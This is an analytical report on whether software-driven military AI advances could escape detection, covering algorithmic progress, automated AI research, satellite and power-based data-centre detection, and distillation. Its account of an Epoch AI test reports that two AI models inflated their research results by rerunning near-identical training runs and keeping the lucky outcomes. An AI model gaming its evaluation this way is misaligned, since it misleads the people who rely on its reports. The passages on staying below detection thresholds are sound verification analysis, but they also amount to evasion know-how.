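# Weak and Ambiguous Signs of Software-Driven Military AI Progress

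## What counts as a sign of military AI progress

States have long judged one another's military preparations by the factories, fuel, test ranges and shipments of parts they require. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because much of its progress consists of better software. A government could gain military power from a more efficient way of training AI models, a model that its builders never release, or a program that speeds up missile design, and none of these need look like an arms build-up. The question is whether other states could remain unaware of a military advance made largely in software until armed forces field it.

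A *software breakout* is a rapid gain in military power that comes mainly from better models and algorithms rather than new hardware. The definition says "mainly" because software always needs hardware to run on. Outsiders can try to track an ordinary buildup, such as a state doubling its stock of chips to train a larger model, by counting the buildings that house the chips. They have nothing new to count if the state instead gets twice as much out of the chips it already owns.

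*Fielding* a capability means giving it to units that can use it in operations. A model that plans air strikes well in a laboratory is of no use to a commander until it runs on the military's own networks and staff officers know how to work with it. Outsiders have a chance to detect the capability in the meantime. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of arms control over technologies with both civilian and military uses, similarly argues that the longer it takes to turn civilian technology into weapons, the easier it is for other states to detect the new capability before it becomes operational.

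They would detect a *signature*, an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, a purchase notice, a test or a leak. The word comes from weapons monitoring. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined which signatures might reveal a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, and found that these varied greatly by type of weapon.

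### Weak and ambiguous signatures

A *weak signature* is a trace that an observer will probably miss even when the activity is going on. For example, a slow leak inside a bathroom wall will eventually leave a stain, but for weeks the owner sees only dry paint. An *ambiguous signature* is a trace that the observer does see, but that is about as likely under an innocent explanation as under a threatening one. A stranger carrying a television out of a neighbour's front door could be a burglar or a removal man, and looking more closely at the television would not help an observer decide which.

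Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War shows that a large military effort can leave only weak signs. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on several methods of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that bombs need. One method, electromagnetic separation, uses equipment that engineers can build from ordinary multiple-use parts. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded that Western intelligence agencies did not detect this effort before the war. Afterwards, Iraq buried some of the machinery in the desert to hide it from United Nations inspectors. Yet the same office judged that producing nuclear material gives off many signatures and offers the best opportunity to detect a secret weapons programme. The strength of a sign therefore depends on where observers look and what instruments they use, as well as on the technology.

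Soviet rockets of the early 1960s had the opposite problem. American intelligence had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme by 1962, according to an estimate quoted by Vaynman and Volpe. But the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so a rocket on its pad could be meant for a scientific mission or a nuclear strike. When the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States asked to inspect civilian as well as military sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the ambiguity had largely gone. Military missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to this divergence between the rockets rather than to better American satellites.

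That history shows why it helps to distinguish weak signatures from ambiguous ones. Better cameras, more informants or longer observation can make a weak signature dependable. They help much less with an ambiguous one, since a sharper photograph of a 1962 booster would have shown the same booster. To resolve ambiguity, an analyst needs another fact that would be unlikely if the innocent explanation were true. The usual measure of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a breakout is under way divided by its probability if one is not. For an ambiguous signature, this ratio is close to one.

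A single adversary can produce both weak signs and ambiguous ones. *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014), a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lists the conditions that future nuclear monitors might face. These include covert tests below the detection threshold and unconventional ways of acquiring nuclear material that present "at best ambiguous signatures".

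### Training, running and measuring AI models

The AI models discussed here consist of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input (a question, a satellite image) into an output. *Training* sets the weights. Chips run examples through the model, compare its output with the desired one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this a huge number of times. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The weights stay fixed, and each use takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

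Training and inference also need different hardware. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one computation and must keep exchanging their adjustments, which takes very fast connections. Inference on text can run on a small group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases a proposal on this difference. A block of 128 chips with fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside could still serve users, but would be of little use for a training run spread over many such blocks. The same difference makes inference harder for an outside observer to detect. Training at the largest scale tends to concentrate equipment in a few places, whereas a military that only wants to use a finished model needs far less equipment and can scatter it across ordinary server rooms.

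Such a military may not have to train a model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines, so the developer has no user account to suspend and no record of the questions people ask. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, another summary of the same safety report, mentions that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. *Distillation* is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire part of its ability without repeating the research behind it.

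Because chips differ in speed, analysts need a common unit for processing power, or *compute*. One such unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the peak performance of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip that is three times as fast counts as three. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the research group Epoch AI put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and expected the most powerful one of 2026 to reach 1.4 million. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts, and satellites may begin to miss facilities below about that size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). At Epoch AI's rate of one gigawatt for around a million American homes, 10 megawatts would supply some 10,000 homes.

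H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, not what the chips are computing or how good the methods are. *Algorithmic progress* means using better methods to get the same AI capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. A data centre can therefore become much more useful to a military without any change in its size in H100-equivalents.

### The inputs to AI progress

The main drivers of AI progress are usually listed as compute, algorithms and data, and skilled people should be included as long as humans do most of the research. Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, has a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips.

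Algorithms are ideas and code. Scher describes algorithmic secrets as often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to guard and easy to move unnoticed. Data takes up storage but otherwise looks like nothing in particular, and its content can be informative only to someone with access. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rule against specialised military models might work by limiting the use of weapons data in training, but they concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

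People are physical, but a researcher at a desk looks like any other office worker. Researchers are worth watching because there are few of them. Scher cites estimates ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and considers tens of thousands reasonable. In a group of that size, a cluster of unexplained departures might stand out. This advantage may not last, because AI companies are working to automate their own researchers' labour, and AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human experts. Once such systems can do most of the research, a secret project would need compute but hardly any staff. Chips would then matter even more as evidence, and informants would be scarcer.

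The inputs to a nuclear weapons programme are much more telling than those to military AI. The programme needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and plants to make them, and at scale these have few innocent uses. Civilian nuclear power uses low-enriched uranium, so the level of enrichment helps to distinguish a power programme from a bomb programme, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. Inspectors can also rely on physical measurement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they told types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives this example and finds nothing comparable for AI. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not handle nuclear material outside international safeguards, except for uses such as naval reactors, so in the view of the Office of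 Technology Assessment, the discovery of an unsafeguarded plant would probably indicate an illegal weapons programme. Finding a data centre full of chips supports no such inference, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) calls computing power much more dual-use than fissile material. Inspectors could track advanced chips somewhat as they track uranium, which is the closest parallel, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sees no obvious nuclear precedent for checking software. Still, the contrast is one of degree. Vaynman and Volpe rate even nuclear technology low on *distinguishability*, the ease with which an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. On their account, inspections were acceptable because nuclear technology is a niche, and an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces or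 industry. An inspector of AI systems could learn a good deal about both.

### From research to fielding

A state can turn AI into military power through six stages: research, computing facilities, use inside the organisation that built the model, adoption by the armed forces, weapons design, and delivery to units. The stages overlap, and a state can skip some of them. It may start at adoption if it downloads an open-weight model, and it does not need weapons design if it only wants faster planning software.

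A software breakout depends on a better method, which comes from research. Much of this research is thinking, coding and small experiments, so the traces it leaves are mostly weak. But Scher cites interviews in which practitioners said that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a team that wants to know whether its idea works at scale will eventually want more chips.

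The need for more chips makes computing facilities a possible sign of military AI progress, but one that is more ambiguous than weak. A very large data centre is hard to hide, mainly because of its cooling equipment, which Epoch AI uses to estimate capacity from satellite images. But the same data centre can train a commercial chatbot one month and a military model the next, and its cooling equipment would look the same.

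The organisation that built a model may then use it internally without releasing it to the public, which is called *internal deployment*. Outsiders have no product to test, and the best model they can examine may be well behind the best one in existence. The model can also contribute to the start of the chain again by writing code and running experiments for its successor.

When armed forces adopt a system, more people outside the laboratory become involved, such as contracting officers, network engineers and the staff who must learn to use it. This makes a leak or a revealing document more likely. The evidence may still be ambiguous, since armed forces also buy software for payroll, translation and spare parts.

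AI can speed up the simulation and comparison of candidate weapon designs, which happens entirely on computers. But a new missile still has to be built and tested, which produces older kinds of evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that longer-range ballistic missiles require extensive flight tests, which other states can readily see. It expected cruise missiles to be harder to detect than ballistic missiles or combat aircraft, partly because companies were developing similar unmanned aircraft for civilian customers. How much warning other states get will depend on how many physical tests designers still need when they have good simulations.

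Fielding is complete when the gain is delivered to units. If the gain consists of new software for equipment that the units already own, the ship, drone or missile battery can look the same after delivery as before. Armed forces already face a similar problem. China, for example, has missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and external observation cannot necessarily determine which one is aboard, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) explains. An inspector with a radiation detector might be able to tell which type of warhead a missile carries, but an inspector who opened the casing of equipment after a software update could find the same circuit boards as before.

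## Progress through better algorithms

Research is the first stage in turning AI into military power, and it leaves the least for outsiders to observe. It produces better algorithms, which are changes to the instructions that chips carry out, sometimes only a few lines long. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, read text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Google researchers published the design in 2017 after fairly small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that these took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100 chips could repeat all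 the experiments in an afternoon.

### How researchers make and measure a gain

Researchers usually test such an idea by training two small models that differ only in the proposed change, then comparing how well they predict text that neither was trained on. The usual measure of success is the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. For example, if the old method needs 10²¹ operations and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4.

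Gains from separate changes do not simply multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several of the changes that separate an LSTM from a modern transformer. The product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold gain.

Outsiders cannot run paired tests on methods that companies keep to themselves, so they estimate the pace of the whole field from released models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and worked out a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

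capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of models that share the same training method and differ in size, and attributed the rest of the growth in capability to b. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out: it is the growth in output that extra labour and machinery cannot explain. To calculate such a remainder, analysts need models they can test and a fair idea of the compute that went into them. A secret laboratory supplies neither.

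Observing a data center would not reveal that its operator had found a better algorithm, since the algorithm changes neither the chips nor the power they draw. Only the work of finding and testing the algorithm leaves physical evidence, so an observer's chance of detecting the progress depends on how many chips that work requires.

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their estimates for the three model families they used ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. Most of the spread comes from k, which was much lower for Meta's Llama 3.1 models than for the two earlier Llama families. They could not explain why. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had published an estimate of close to threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose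 the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

These differences compound quickly. At threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of nine times as many after two years; at sixfold, 36 times as many. By then, an analyst who knew exactly how many chips a rival owned would still be unsure of their usefulness by a factor of four, even if the rival kept pace with everyone else, which it might not. A chip count is therefore a poor guide to what a particular laboratory can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability, although it attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs.

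Price is a separate measure, and it falls faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

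The 13-fold figure reflects more than algorithmic progress. It also reflects cheaper hardware, commercial pricing, and developers spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, for instance through distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a figure of 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models on the same science exam after adjusting for hardware, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That is close to the older estimate for training compute. A state with its own chips cannot count on savings from price competition. But once it has a finished model, any reduction in the computing power needed to run it means that fewer chips can serve the same number of military users.

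Ho and colleagues find that frontier models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute stayed the same, better algorithms would add around 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a state that bought no new chips would keep more than half the usual pace. This assumes that an algorithm helps as much at one level of training compute as at another, and there is good evidence against that assumption.

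### Inventing methods with few chips

Barnett studied how much compute researchers need to invent better algorithms. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then checked how many of the experiments would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

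Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of computation. Many of these rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. A few still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Scher calls a cluster of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

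Researchers are using more compute. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, Barnett found that the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware 2.1-fold, both faster than chips were getting cheaper. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. He suggests that caps at that level might slow progress. But 1,000 H100s would draw only about 1 megawatt, and satellites may begin to miss facilities at about 10 megawatts. Inspectors with access to purchase records or cloud accounts might notice such an increase long before satellites could.

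Barnett's figures come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of methods in larger models. They also leave out any secret inventions at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. A team with only eight chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, and Barnett expects it would also look for different kinds of innovation.

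His count also gives all 36 innovations equal weight, a limitation that matters more for judging a breakout. Half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress if the most valuable ones were among those that needed more chips.

### Confirming methods at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains are very uneven. They set out to explain the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer, measured the loss in efficiency, and found that most had increased efficiency less than twofold. Even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

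They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and found that the transformers' efficiency advantage grew as the models improved. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a lower level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data added a further factor of 3.7, and this change also matters more in bigger runs. All other innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 transformer advantage by these two factors gives a total of about 3,360.

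The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of efficiency counts equally. That total includes only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which are smaller by a factor of 6.5 than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. The 88% figure also depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest models had only 29 million weights, and they acknowledge that the multipliers are sensitive to the trend they measured for LSTMs. Their analysis stops in 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason at length, so it does not show whether more recent improvements depend on scale to the same degree.

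If the pattern holds, a secret team with few chips may drop its best idea because it looks mediocre in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute can keep researchers from discovering an improvement as well as from benefiting from it. Extra chips would solve this problem, but Scher points out that they would also make the team easier to detect.

How much easier depends on the scale at which the advantage shows up. The reference point for 2023 in this work is a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so eight of them running at 40% of that speed would finish such a run in about seven weeks. That is slow, but nobody would see it from outside. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size of the largest in 2025, would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than nine months at the same efficiency. The evidence for scale dependence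 is therefore less reassuring to an observer than it first seems. A secret programme would need a visible facility only if it had to confirm its ideas near the present frontier, and even then the facility might pass for a commercial one.

A military may also be content with models well below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds the largest effects of technical progress there, with the compute needed for modest levels of capability falling by up to 8,000-fold over the period studied. This is in tension with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models, but they compared methods at a given amount of compute rather than tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The 8,000-fold figure is also an extreme case that includes tricks peculiar to particular developers and models. For a task such as sorting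 intercepted messages, though, the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly modest capability is the relevant measure.

### Automated research on fixed hardware

All of this concerns research by people, but AI companies now hand much of the work to their own models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents write code, run experiments and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI systems did the whole job, each improvement could produce better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. The purest form of software breakout would be the extreme version of this process, which forecasters call a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress accelerates rapidly although the stock of chips hardly grows.

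The main objection is that ideas need testing and tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to represent this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes the work of both people and AI systems. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress about 3.5-fold, and a hundred times as much speeds it up about 13-fold. In this model, limited compute slows progress but never stops it from accelerating. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress, because additional researchers would eventually only wait for compute.

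In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model implied that it could do so readily. When they accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow along with the largest models, they found instead that compute was a bottleneck. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued the same year that such bottlenecks would probably not slow progress much until late in the process, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and capable AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. The disagreement depends mainly on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and there is little public evidence about that.

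Sceptics have since gained another argument from scale dependence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so with fixed compute, capabilities would eventually stop growing however good the algorithms became. But the paper adds that an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

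In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) answers yes but argues that the effect is small. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company would calculate a gain of about 3.3. Part of this gain comes from the larger training run, so to estimate progress with a fixed supply of chips, the company should instead test the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 compute budget. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5. This reduction is too small to settle the argument. The outcome depends on how companies actually measure their progress, which Davidson has to guess, and he asks them to publish the figures.

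### Evidence from tests and laboratories

Epoch AI has tested whether current models can carry out a research project by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, and measured them against a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

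GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's method made training much slower, and without correcting for that, its figure would be 35%. Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but did not fully solve the task.

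One test built around one human paper cannot show how quickly this will change, and Owen and Bye consider recent progress exceptionally fast. Each model's work amounted to about 16 days on a single eight-chip server, which no outsider would have noticed. But people had to check everything the models reported, and if a secret programme needs skilled people to check its AI researchers, those people might leave or talk.

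A month later, evidence from inside a leading company pointed to much faster progress. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

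This does not contradict Epoch AI's result, because Anthropic's models work alongside expert staff and do not have to complete whole projects alone. It also does not show that research can accelerate on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's hardware was not fixed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. When he accounts for that growth in compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, a state that wanted the full benefit would also expand its research compute, which other states might notice.

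Even METR's close access to Anthropic left much unclear. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence service would normally have far less evidence.

It could still watch for an acceleration in the models that a country releases. Ho and colleagues tested this idea on simulated benchmark data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38), which justifies little more than further investigation. A laboratory can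 also avoid the test by not releasing its models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and distillation

Governments can also overlook progress that nobody has tried to hide. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks. It surprised US officials, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. DeepSeek had put the weights online along with a paper explaining how it trained the model. A month earlier it had published a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1. According to that report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules.

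A cluster of that size draws roughly 2 megawatts, so satellites might well have missed it, but anyone could read the report. People were surprised because of how little attention they had paid to the published evidence and how they had interpreted it. The case suggests that a programme that published nothing could get close to the frontier with a training cluster too small to stand out from above, although the published figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. It does not show how long such a programme could have stayed hidden.

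Soon after the release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. To distill a stronger model that belongs to someone else and is available only as an online service, a developer has to open accounts with the owner, send very large numbers of questions and save the answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on the practice, which concerns traces in the copied company's own records.

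Those traces are of little use to a government without access to the records, and a company has to recognise them before it can report them. Someone who spreads the questions over many accounts can look like many ordinary customers, and bulk requests can also come from a business that uses the model to process millions of documents. Even if the company establishes that someone distilled its model, that does not show whether the copy is for a commercial chatbot or an army. A state that distils an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such records.

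## What computing facilities reveal

A state that trains AI models on its own machines needs a building, electricity and cooling equipment. Outsiders can look for all three without the state's help. They can then estimate how much computing a site could do, but it is much harder to find out what the site is computing.

### Finding and sizing a data centre

The research group Epoch AI compiles its database of large AI data centres mostly from public sources, according to its *Methodology*. The search usually starts with a written clue, such as a company announcement, local news story or social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. According to the Federation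 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, even very large data centres may be impractical to find from images alone, because the buildings can look too generic.

The main hall of a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. American builders normally need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute. The permit documents often list the number and capacity of the generators, and some include the owner's name and blueprints. Other countries may publish much less.

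Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three features for estimating size, since the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. In principle the answer could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

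Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Using several independent sources reduces the risk of such mistakes. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

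Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes satellite images of workers clearing land for a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 2021, more than two years before the first building began operating in April 2024. A second building followed that November and a third around June 2026. One building had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. But Epoch AI puts each building's IT power at only 79 megawatts, so even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity can far exceed the power the computers draw.

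Converting a site's power into compute requires knowing which chips it contains. Epoch AI infers this from estimates of what each company has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For Omaha, it assumes four types of Google's own chips, which together could perform 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so the site is equivalent to roughly 199,000 H100s.

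How much compute a building can run on a given amount of power depends heavily on its chips. The first and third buildings at Omaha each have an estimated IT power of 79 megawatts, but the first holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third about 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fifth building, due in 2028, to hold about 401,000 on the same power. Google's chip purchases are fairly well known, but an analyst who did not know which chips a foreign defence ministry had bought could misjudge its compute several-fold, even with a perfect measurement of its power supply.

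Satellite images show a site's construction better than its operation. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still going up in August. Once a site is running, ordinary images show little more than parked cars. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which might be enough to show waste heat from a working site.

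When Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025, it listed 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are still in the United States, where permits and company statements are easiest to get. A database that relies on such public sources is likely to be weakest for countries that publish little, which may include those whose military programmes worry other states most.

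### The 10-megawatt threshold

In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, and much less detectable below that size. The reason is again cooling. A 10-megawatt site normally uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building would look odd.

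A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. A good satellite can photograph such a unit, but the sign is ambiguous because many shops and offices have one too.

Electricity records have the same limitation. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. Cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and 137 have been identified in the United States alone. A 100-kilowatt site is one of millions of commercial customers. The records also belong to utilities, and a foreign government cannot normally ask them for their customers'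 bills.

The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten take this as proof that sites of 10 megawatts can be detected, but leave open whether smaller ones can be. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. Deliberate concealment could also make larger sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

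The threshold is also a limit on heat, and chips keep delivering more computing per watt. Ten megawatts would support about 5,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those in Omaha's first building, 14,000 with those in the third, and about 50,000 with those Epoch AI expects in the fifth. The amount of computing that satellites can miss will therefore grow, even if they never get worse at finding data centres.

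### Counting chips

Analysts can also look for computing power by tracking chip sales, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Analysts can therefore estimate how many advanced AI chips exist worldwide and then try to work out who owns them.

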